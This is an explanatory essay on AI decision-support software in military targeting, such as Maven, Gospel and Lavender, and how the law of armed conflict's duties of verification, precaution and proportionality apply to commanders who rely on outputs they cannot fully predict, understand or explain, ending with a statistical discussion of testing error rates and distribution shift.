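# AI decision support for military commanders and the limits of predicting, understanding and explaining it under the law of armed conflict

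## AI decision-support systems and what it means to predict, understand and explain them

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to find possible targets in drone video, estimate how many civilians a bomb would harm and propose which weapon to send. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, places its duties on people, so a commander must still check that a target is lawful and weigh the expected civilian harm. Commanders often cannot fully predict what the software will output, understand how it works or learn why it gave a particular answer.

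Two reports from 2024 frame much of the discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, launched them together that May. In announcing the launch, the Geneva Academy (2024) asked what the legal implications of these tools are, what new risks they might create for civilians and how design and use could reduce those risks. One report, dated March 2024, came out of a consultation with experts. The other, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, is a study that the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. He argues that every output carries uncertainties, assumptions and biases that the user has to gauge, and that more complex software makes this harder and leaves less room for human judgement. In a preface, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use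 such tools, provided they can understand and challenge the outputs and have enough time to do so.

### From intelligence to attack

Staff begin preparing an attack long before anyone fires. They gather and merge intelligence, map the terrain and its civilian buildings, detect and track objects, work out what role a possible target plays for the enemy, compare plans, match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to the surroundings. During the attack they watch for changes that should stop it, and afterwards they assess the result. Holland Michel's ICRC study describes uses for software throughout this process. Software used early on can matter as much as software used just before firing. If mapping software puts a clinic in the wrong place, every later estimate for that area will be based on that error.

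When a drone captures an image of a vehicle at the edge of a village, a descriptive output labels what the sensor recorded, such as "armoured fighting vehicle". A predictive output goes beyond what was recorded. The ICRC gives the example of a prediction, with 85 per cent confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat. A prescriptive output proposes a response, which in the same example is a strike with long-range artillery.

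The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, produces both descriptions and recommendations. Its image software draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and a separate recommender proposes weapons and munitions for each of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The further an output moves from description, the more assumptions it contains. A vehicle's length can be measured, but judging whether the vehicle poses a threat depends on assumptions about what counts as a sign of threat, which come from people or from training data.

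### Written rules and learned rules

Traditional military software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A tool that calculates an aircraft's range applies a formula, and the same fuel and speed always give the same answer. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use this example to illustrate the automation that armies had for decades before AI. Anyone can trace the result back through the formula, but someone has to think of every rule in advance. Older tools for estimating collateral damage, for example, may fail to account for a car that happens to pass the target at the moment of the strike.

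In machine learning, engineers collect many examples labelled with the right answer, such as images marked "tank" or "truck". A training procedure then adjusts the system's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match those answers. The system's rule for recognising a tank is the whole set of numbers, not a description that someone wrote, and it may rely on any pattern that helped to sort the examples, including patterns that no one intended. Holland Michel's ICRC study describes SKYNET, a US data-analysis system that rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to Al Qaeda than many actual members, based on his location and phone use. A reporter who covers militants may travel and use the phone in much the same way as they do.

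According to the same study, learned systems may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. An image classifier with fixed parameters ordinarily gives identical images the same score, but no two images from the field are identical, and a slight change of light or angle can change the label.

A language model is also a product of machine learning. Unlike an image classifier, which takes in pixels and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a number for how strongly the image matches, a language model takes in text and produces text, one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the software picks from the continuations that training made probable, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Because the output is open-ended, testers cannot catch errors simply by counting right and wrong labels. For example, a summary of forty intelligence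 reports can leave out the one sentence that mattered. Maven contains both kinds of software. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian news report from March 2026 that draws on Reuters, describes automatic detection of vehicles and buildings and mentions the use of Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, inside the platform.

Either kind can enter service as a frozen system, whose parameters stay fixed between approved updates. Under continued learning, a system changes its own parameters using new data after it enters service, so the version a commander uses in June may differ from the one testers examined in March.

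### Predictability, understandability and explainability

Suppose decision-support software flags a vehicle at the edge of a village as a tank. Predictability is how well one can say in advance what the system will output in given conditions, and how often it will be wrong in them. Understandability is how well its users can grasp how it works, what it can do and where it fails. Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for this flag in a form that a person can check.

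*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, and applies the idea at scales ranging from a single query to a single system to whole social environments. The choice of scale matters to a commander because a unit may know that its classifier mislabels about four vehicles in a hundred on a particular road in a particular season, without knowing whether it has mislabelled the vehicle now on the screen.

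That unit can predict how often its classifier will err under similar conditions, because testers ran the frozen software on thousands of images from the same sensor over the same terrain and counted the errors. But nobody on the staff can say how the software separates a tank from a tractor, and it gives no reason for the flag.

The same unit might instead be fighting in a city in winter, against an enemy that sets out inflatable decoys. Its engineers have told the staff that the classifier was trained on images of open country in summer, that it depends heavily on outline and heat, and that snow and camouflage nets make it less accurate. The staff understand their system better than most users do. They still cannot say how often it will be wrong in the city, because no one has counted its errors in such a place, and their general knowledge does not tell them why it flagged a particular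 vehicle.

A user can also have an explanation of a system's output without understanding the system or being able to predict it. Suppose a display highlights the part of the image that raised the score, in this case a long tube above the hull. An analyst compares it with a second image and sees that the tube is the boom of a drilling rig. The explanation has helped the analyst check the score, even if the analyst knows nothing about the training data or the error rate. This assumes that the highlighted part actually raised the score, which is not guaranteed.

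Rule-based software comes closest to being predictable, understandable and explainable at once. A rule that flags every tracked vehicle longer than six metres is easy to understand, and the rule itself is the reason for any flag. But the rule alone is not enough to predict the error rate, which also depends on how many bulldozers use the road.

Writers in this field use these terms differently. The expert consultation report of March 2024 treats explainability as part of understandability. The ICRC names all three terms in its preface to Holland Michel's study, but he writes mostly about predictability and understandability, which he had also covered in a UN study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI from a Canadian think tank, adds interpretability and reliability, and groups them all under transparency.

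Explainability should be kept separate from prediction and understanding because a commander can be well trained on a system and still have no reasons to check for its assessment of the vehicle in front of the drone. The distinction also matters legally. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), one contributor asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the sense of telling military from civilian, when no one can explain its outcome. The question is hard mainly because a system can perform well in tests without giving reasons for its outputs.

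### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC treats such weapons and decision-support systems as separate areas of concern. A decision-support system produces an output that has no effect until a person acts on it. Both may use the same underlying software. For example, a classifier that draws a box around a tank for an analyst could also guide a munition if engineers connected it to one.

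The distinction therefore depends on what the person does between the box and the strike, which varies widely. In an older process, one analyst might detect the vehicle, another judge its role and an officer choose the weapon, and each had a chance to notice a mistake. An integrated system can carry out all these steps and present a single plan for a person to approve or reject. Holland Michel argues in the ICRC study that when the system is complex enough, the person decides only whether to trust the software, and he cites a nickname for this, the "I-believe button".

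He also insists that a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision. Both points seem right. The officer who approves the strike remains responsible for it, but an officer with a few seconds, one plan and no independent information adds very little that an autonomous weapon would lack. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some reported cases it appears to weaken it. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) proposes constraints on the design and use of these systems to preserve human judgement in legal determinations about the use of force.

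### The case for these systems, and who uses them

Militaries want AI decision support so that they can process more data and work faster. Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can look at, and an air-defence crew is too small to watch the whole sky. In one early experiment cited in Holland Michel's ICRC study, a planning tool cut a sixteen-hour process to twenty minutes. A 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The report quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. Advocates also expect more consistent decisions, because software does not tire.

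The humanitarian argument for these systems relies on the same capacity. Commanders must consider the information available to them, and good software can show them more of it. Many current tools for estimating collateral damage are static, so staff must rerun them by hand when something changes. A dynamic tool could update its estimate as people enter the blast radius. Software can also keep protected places visible on the screen, as Maven does by outlining no-strike zones in blue.

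In 2015, a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was attacked after being misidentified as a Taliban compound. Operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the error. Having the list in the system might have prevented the strike, but this protection depended on people entering the data.

Speed can also put civilians at risk. The ICRC points out that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Faster target production also allows more attacks. A former Israeli official claimed that Gospel, a system the Israeli military uses, produced 100 targets in a day, whereas staff had previously produced 50 a year in Gaza. Total harm could therefore rise even if each strike became more precise.

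There is little evidence that military AI has better protected civilians in practice. Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm increased when US forces introduced Maven there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change over the same period. Maven began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage, and the early version was much narrower than today's platform. Even with these caveats, the Somalia findings weigh against presenting better protection of civilians as a proven result.

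The United States is the best-documented user of these systems. Every US combatant command, the top level of its operational headquarters, uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and US forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026. Many of these people may never deal with a target, because the Pentagon now also runs logistics, readiness and budgeting data through the platform, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes.

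NATO acquired a version in March 2025. Besides Gospel, Israeli forces in Gaza have used Lavender, a database that marks people as suspected fighters. Nadibaidze and colleagues also review reported uses in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They warn that without privileged access it is hard to establish exactly which technology a system contains, or what part it played in a particular decision to use force.

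## What the law asks of a commander who relies on uncertain information

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They concern what commanders check, expect and decide before and during an attack. Whether the attack hit the right target therefore does not by itself show whether the commander complied with them.

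### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may meet this test while it carries an army's supplies and fail it after the army has moved on.

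Article 57, quoted here from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, sets out the precautions. It begins with a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations in general, including the staff work that precedes an attack. The more specific duties apply to those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

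Checking may still leave doubt. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a narrower rule for objects, covering only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

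If an analyst thinks that a vehicle flagged as a tank might be a tractor, the presumption in Article 52 does not quite fit. The analyst doubts what the object is, and the presumption covers doubt about how an object of a known kind is being used. The duty to verify still applies, and so does Article 50 if the analyst doubts whether the driver is a fighter.

Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality, and it gives no way to measure one against the other. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, described a clear case on each side in a 2000 report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Commanders may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are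 knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump from attack. Between those cases, the committee wrote, people have to compare unlike things, and a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently.

Doubt about the target affects this comparison too. If the vehicle may well be a tractor, the commander can anticipate less military advantage from destroying it, and the driver becomes a possible civilian casualty.

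### Custom and the states outside the treaty

The United States and Israel, two of the heaviest users of AI in targeting, have not joined the Protocol. Customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist both in the Protocol and as custom, and the customary versions apply to wars between states and to conflicts with armed groups.

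Most of the duties above also exist in customary law. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of armed conflict, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty to take precautions. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary in both international and non-international armed conflicts. Vestner (2024) notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that proportionality is also customary law. The ICTY committee found that the definition of a military objective was generally accepted, although the United States and France had not joined the treaty at the time (France did in 2001).

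American lawyers have disagreed with parts of this. W. Hays Parks, a senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, criticised the Protocol's definition of a military objective for giving too little weight to an enemy's capacity to sustain a war, including economic targets such as export industries. Read broadly, that idea could make an oil refinery a target because it earns money for an army, even if the army uses none of its fuel. With the same data and the same accuracy, software that ranks targets by their value to the enemy would then produce a longer list under the wider definition than under the Protocol's.

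The presumption of civilian status has been more contentious. In earlier editions of its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the US position much closer to the Protocol, but the wording still differs. "Indicates" could describe fairly weak evidence, whereas under Article 50 any real doubt is enough to protect the person.

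### What "feasible" means

The duty to verify covers only what is feasible, because an army required to do everything possible would never finish checking. The drafters of the Protocol discussed the word "feasible" at length, and it is usually explained as "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. West (2024) reports in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that the United Kingdom and other delegations wanted to count all circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC, in its commentary on the Protocol, considered this too broad because it would let a commander put the success of the mission ahead of the civilians.

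Wolf interprets a precaution as "feasible" when its humanitarian benefit, measured by the number of civilians it would save from death or injury, outweighs its military burden. That burden may include delay, the use of staff and equipment, added risk to the attacker's own troops, or a lower chance of hitting the target. This makes the duty to verify unusual, because a state may argue that a particular check is too burdensome but may not argue the same about avoiding deliberate attacks on civilian objects.

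In the village, for example, the staff could hold the strike for twenty minutes while they use a second drone to look at the vehicle from the side. If the vehicle is parked and no friendly troops are near, waiting carries little risk and might save a farmer's life, so the second look is feasible. If the vehicle is driving towards a patrol, soldiers could die in those twenty minutes.

Wolf adds that this comparison does not apply the standard of proportionality. The drawbacks and benefits need not be in balance, but someone has to decide which prevail. He also says that if a check is infeasible and an attack goes ahead without it, the attack must still satisfy the basic duty of distinction and the rule of proportionality.

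His reading is clear but hard to apply evenly. A commander feels the disadvantages of delay at once, while the benefit of a check is uncertain and goes to people the commander will never meet. Staff will tend to undervalue a check unless they have some estimate of how often it catches a mistake.

Verification also starts well before the final approval. Wolf argues that it covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians. In his example, staff gather evidence carefully and rightly conclude that a factory is a military objective. To protect the pilots, their superiors order the attack from a great height, from which the crew cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby, and the bombs hit one of those despite the staff's careful work. For a unit that uses decision-support software, the duty to verify therefore extends to choosing the software and deciding which features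 it looks for, before an officer sees any flag.

Wolf and West disagree about that choice. West argues that states must use software, if feasible, where it identifies targets or estimates civilian harm better than people do, and that the law prohibits relying on it where it does worse than the available analysts. Wolf imagines a slow human method with fewer false positives and a faster one that uses AI. He considers choosing the slow method a possible precaution that, like any other, has a military disadvantage, so the faster and less accurate method is not automatically unlawful.

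Wolf's approach fits the word "feasible" better. An army may use a less accurate sensor when the better one is elsewhere, and there seems to be no reason to treat software differently. But West's stricter rule has a practical advantage, because it prevents commanders from simply arguing that speed is always worth some loss of accuracy.

### The reasonable commander

Two commanders with the same evidence may reach different conclusions, and either may turn out to be wrong. The standard for judging them goes back to *The Hostages Trial*, in which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers from July 1947 to February 1948. The trial dealt mainly with reprisal killings in occupied countries, but one defendant, General Lothar Rendulic, was also charged over the widespread destruction his army carried out as it retreated through Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province.

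Rendulic pleaded military necessity for the destruction of Finnmark. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), he relied on the military situation "as it then appeared to him". In spring 1944 Finland, Germany's ally, had tried to negotiate peace with the Soviet Union, and a Soviet offensive began that June. In a passage quoted in Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*, the judges declined to decide whether urgent necessity had existed. They asked instead whether his decision stayed "within the limits of honest judgment", given the situation he faced, and acquitted him on this charge. They convicted him on other counts and sentenced him to twenty years, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*.

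Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, courts judge a commander on the information available at the time and do not punish an honest mistake about the facts. The case is an awkward precedent, because about sixteen months before the judgment, the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, partly over the destruction for which Rendulic was acquitted. The honesty standard is also weak, because a careless commander can be sincere.

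Later formulations also require competence. Vestner cites the ICRC's commentary, under which a proportionality assessment must not be purely subjective and must rest on good faith and common sense. Vestner also cites other scholars who want combatants to act honestly and competently.

In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial judges convicted the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. They tested proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who ignores an available report fails this test even if he sincerely believes that no civilians are present.

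The judges noted that the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", so the actual damage does not settle whether an attack broke it. They also cited a declaration Germany made when it ratified the Protocol, which says that a decision must be judged on all the information available to the person responsible at the time, and not with hindsight. The United Kingdom made a similar declaration, which refers to information from all sources "reasonably available" to commanders. Because of the word "reasonably", this could include a report that a commander did not have but could easily have obtained.

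The judgment gives commanders only limited protection. In one shelling incident, about half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because the civilian harm that could be expected when Galić's forces planned it was excessive.

The ICTY committee's report on the NATO campaign shows how the standard applies to an organisation. Paragraph 29 calls the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct the troops to use available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use. If precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily prove them inadequate.

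The last point suits software, because testers can measure its error rate across many cases, but it can also excuse too much. Even a very high success rate can leave many civilians dead if there are very many strikes, and an overall rate may hide poor performance in a particular village or season.

The committee's report carries less authority than a judgment. The committee was advising the prosecutor on whether to open an investigation, worked mainly from public documents and tended to assume that NATO's statements were honest. It recommended against investigating. Its formula for close questions of proportionality, that the relative values should be those of the "reasonable military commander", has nevertheless lasted.

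### How certain a commander must be

A commander cannot tell from the word "reasonable" whether to attack on a 60 per cent chance that a target is lawful. The Protocol sets no degree of certainty, and Vestner finds no clearly established customary rule either. Courts, governments and scholars have offered different formulas for the certainty required.

The ICTY judges in the Galić case held that an attacker may target a person only when it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex can count as evidence. This test does not define how strong the belief must be.

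When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the ICRC rejected the criminal standard of proof for the battlefield and referred to the level of certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Under that standard, an army with three drones overhead has to be more certain than a patrol under fire, because it can gather more information before it attacks.

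The United States set a much higher standard of certainty for some of its drone strikes. From 2013, its policy for attacks on suspected terrorists outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The government did not claim that the law required this standard.

Vestner argues that a threshold of certainty must be at least 50 per cent, because below that the attacker is more uncertain than certain, which amounts to doubt. He gives 80 per cent as an example of what an army might set, and accepts that the figure could vary with the target, the situation and the expected harm to civilians.

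If an army attacks a hundred people, each with an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter, about twenty of them will be civilians. If the chance is just over 50 per cent, nearly half will be. A threshold that low would also give the presumption in Article 50 almost no effect, since commanders would follow whichever possibility seemed more likely. But if any doubt ruled out an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, because intelligence is rarely complete.

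The serious disagreement lies between these extremes and is mostly about whether the required level of certainty should vary with the circumstances. Those who think it should point out that waiting can also lead to deaths. A commander who sees what may be a rocket crew preparing to fire at a town has more reason to act on weak evidence than one who sees the same people eating lunch. The danger is that a commander can justify acting on weaker evidence simply by calling a target important, and the temptation to do so grows with the target's importance. A fixed minimum for everyone would prevent this, but no state or court has secured agreement on one.

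There is good reason to let the required certainty vary, provided it never falls below a minimum well over 50 per cent. Article 50 is meant to give civilians the benefit of the doubt, and an attack made at close to even odds denies them that. A numerical threshold also helps only if the estimates measured against it are accurate. If an officer requires 80 per cent certainty but relies on a source whose "80 per cent" estimates are right half the time, the officer is actually applying a threshold of 50 per cent.

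### Two questions, and an informant of unknown record

Under the formula from the Galić case, the reasonable person first makes reasonable use of the available information to form a view of the situation, then decides whether to attack in light of that view. When the information comes from a source that may be wrong, this raises two questions. Was the commander's view of the source's reliability reasonable? Given that view, was it reasonable to act on the information?

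Commanders faced these questions long before AI. Suppose a man unknown to the staff phones to report that fighters are storing rockets in a house at the edge of a town. He sounds certain, but the intelligence officer has no record of earlier reports from him.

The commander first has to judge how reliable the informant is. His confident tone proves little. The staff can ask how he knows, whether he saw the rockets himself and whether he has a quarrel with the owner of the house. They can also check whether details he could not have guessed match what they already know. If they can do none of this, the commander can reasonably conclude only that the man's reliability is unknown, which is different from finding him unreliable and even more different from finding him reliable. A commander who treats him as reliable because the last informant was right is making a mistake.

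A commander who recognises how uncertain the report is must then decide whether to attack. A house is normally a civilian object, so Article 52 requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that nobody is using it for military purposes. If a drone could watch the house through the afternoon, checking is feasible and an immediate strike is not reasonable. If an aircraft crew reports rockets rising from the yard, the commander has independent evidence and depends little on the informant. If there is no second source and no way to get one, the commander must not attack the house, however valuable the target would be.

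Asking separately how a commander formed a belief and how he acted on it shows where a decision went wrong. One commander may correctly judge that the informant is a stranger with an unchecked story, and bomb the house anyway. Another may wrongly believe that the informant has been right twenty times, and then act as a careful officer would on such a record. The second commander's mistake lies in how he came to believe in the record, though the belief may have been reasonable if a clerk mixed up two files and nobody could have noticed. Whether either commander is also criminally liable is a separate question.

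Errors in trusted information can survive review. On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about fifteen. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office. According to the ICTY committee, an intelligence officer had located the office's street address with a land navigation method that gives only an approximate position and is unsuitable for aerial targeting. Reviewers then checked the coordinates against databases, but none of these contained the embassy's correct location, and the review was circular because it compared the target sheet with information that an analyst had already entered. Late in the process, another officer began to suspect a mistake, but the senior managers who might have stopped the strike were never told.

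The committee traced the failure to inadequate databases and the mistaken assumption that their contents had to be accurate. Because the checks relied on the same source, they amounted to a single check. The organisation failed on the first of the two questions. If the building had been the procurement office, attacking it might well have been lawful. The committee also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. This may be fair to the individuals, but it shows how easily an error from a shared source can spread through an organisation without anyone being responsible for catching it.

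Like the informant, decision-support software can come to a unit without a record in the place where the unit is fighting, and like the databases, users can come to treat it as authoritative though nobody has checked it. Testers can run the software on thousands of known cases before anyone relies on it, which they cannot do with a man on the telephone. But a fault in software can recur at every headquarters that uses it, while an informant who is wrong misleads a commander about one house.

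### Appropriate care, and whether AI changes the standard

None of the duties above is specific to AI, and no treaty rule requires a commander to obtain an explanation before acting on a report. The Protocol applies to software as it does to an informant or a photograph. Its Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, does not single out AI either. It is disputed whether the duty to verify can indirectly make an explanation necessary.

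In 2023 the United States drew up the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed when West wrote in September 2024. These states undertake to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. People who use it or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand what it can and cannot do, judge it in context and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The relevant defence staff should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

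The term "appropriate care" comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012, not from the law of armed conflict. The United States prefers this kind of language to "meaningful human control", which many other states and campaigners use. West takes "appropriate care" to mean that people make conscious, context-specific decisions, and that they know how the system functions, have trained on it, know the target and its surroundings, and understand the law. On this reading, the phrase adds little to what the law already requires of a reasonable commander.

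West says more specifically that before relying on AI for targeting, commanders should know how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system can tell military from civilian, how often its data is updated and how it weighs new information against old. They should also know how cautious its designers have made it in ambiguous cases. A commander who has these answers can reasonably judge how reliable the system is, even though the answers don't explain why it flagged a particular vehicle.

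AI may change what people regard as reasonable, even if the written rules stay the same. For example, once an army has a tool that reliably finds civilians whom its analysts miss, a commander who leaves it off will struggle to claim to have done everything feasible.

According to Vestner, programmers cannot code "doubt" or "excessive", so an army that wants software to apply these ideas has to turn them into numbers. He expects preset levels of statistical certainty to replace the standard of the reasonable commander acting in good faith. A precaution might count as infeasible, for example, if it prevents civilian harm in fewer than 20 per cent of cases and would seriously hamper the operation. He also cites a computational model of proportionality that assigns weights and probabilities to civilian harm and to military gains, such as captured ground or lower enemy morale, and then compares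 the two. He thinks it more plausible that the numbers will spread to decisions people make without AI than that they will apply only to machines, because an army finds it simpler to use one set of definitions.

A written threshold can be criticised, compared between allies and checked afterwards, which is hardly possible with a commander's instinct. But Vestner is only predicting that governments will adopt such thresholds, and they have reasons to resist. As he acknowledges, vague rules leave them more discretion, and according to the Pentagon's manual, the comparison in proportionality may not be suited to quantitative analysis. A numerical threshold also still depends on a value judgement, such as how much lowering enemy morale is worth against a child's life. Someone makes that judgement earlier, perhaps in an office far from the attack, and the commander who applies the threshold may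 not know that anyone made it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl fears that people who use AI may move from legal judgement to probabilistic reasoning without noticing or choosing to. Lawyers have long imagined the person who applies the law of armed conflict as rational, unbiased and in control of the available tools, and companies now present AI as meeting this ideal. Greipl argues that the systems contain their own assumptions and work from probabilities in a way that differs from legal judgement.

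Her example is software that identifies threats by how people walk or behave. A civilian who uses a walking aid, or moves in a way that the training data did not include, could appear to be a threat, and an officer who shares the same assumptions would see nothing odd in the result. If most commanders accepted such results, doing so might begin to seem reasonable. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it cannot be the whole test. Everyone who reviewed the embassy target in 1999 relied on the same databases, which were wrong.

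## Testing and legal review before use

Unlike an unknown informant, software can come with a test record. If the software is not changed after testing, the record describes the version the commander uses. The record's usefulness depends on how many cases the testers used and how closely those cases resemble the war.

### What a count of errors can establish

Suppose testers show the vehicle classifier 300 images of tractors, lorries and buses, and it labels none of them as a tank. Software that occasionally makes this mistake could also pass the test by luck, so the result does not prove that the classifier never makes it. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is about 22 per cent for an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and about 5 per cent for an error rate of 1 per cent.

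If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence, the usual statistical standard, that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent. A higher rate would produce such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. The result does not show that the rate is zero. Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives the approximate upper limit, so testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

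In a larger test, the classifier might label 50 out of 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks. Its measured false positive rate, the share of unlawful targets that it flags as targets, is 5 per cent. A different thousand vehicles would have given a slightly different count. The usual measure of this variation is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent range extends about twice that far on each side. The Wilson method, which works better for low rates, gives a range of roughly 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. If the software then examines 2,000 similar civilian vehicles in a month, the staff should expect between 76 and 130 false flags.

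Both calculations assume independent trials, and testers can easily break that assumption without noticing. For example, three hundred frames of drone video may show only ten vehicles. If the software gets all of a vehicle's frames right or all of them wrong, the testers have in effect run ten trials, and ten successes are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent.

Testing many versions of a system causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and tests each on 300 fresh images. The chance that at least one version makes no errors is about 63 per cent. A buyer who sees only that version's result will overestimate its accuracy. The remedy is to test the chosen version once more, on images that the developer has never seen.

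Someone has to decide what counts as an error before testers can measure a language model's error rate. If a summary leaves out a sentence about children in a building, one grader may record a serious failure and another may treat it as a matter of style. Testers can write the grading rules in advance and run each question several times, but the error rate then depends on those rules as well as on the software.

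### Why war differs from the test

The range of 3.8 to 6.5 per cent applies only if the vehicles in the field resemble those in the test. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test images showed summer fields and 100 showed snow, and the software made 27 errors in summer and 23 in snow. The overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but it is 3 per cent in summer and 23 per cent in snow, with a range of about 16 to 32 per cent for snow. A unit that fights all winter will see an error rate far above the range in the test report, even though the testers counted correctly.

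Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it is used on. If a system has been tested only on images of summer fields, testing it on more of them would narrow the estimated range of its error rate but would not make that range any more accurate for winter.

War produces such shifts partly because data is scarce, especially on an enemy's newest equipment. Armies can photograph their own vehicles on a training ground as often as they like, but they may have only a few dozen images of an enemy vehicle, many of them from parades. Civilian vehicles vary even more than military ones, and images collected in one country may include none of the farm machinery common in another.

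Weather, terrain, camera angle and time of day change what the sensor records. Snow covers a vehicle's outline, dust and smoke hide parts of it, and its shape looks different from directly overhead than from the side. Infrared cameras rely on differences in heat, so a parked vehicle can be hard to pick out around dawn and dusk, when it can be almost the same temperature as the ground beneath it.

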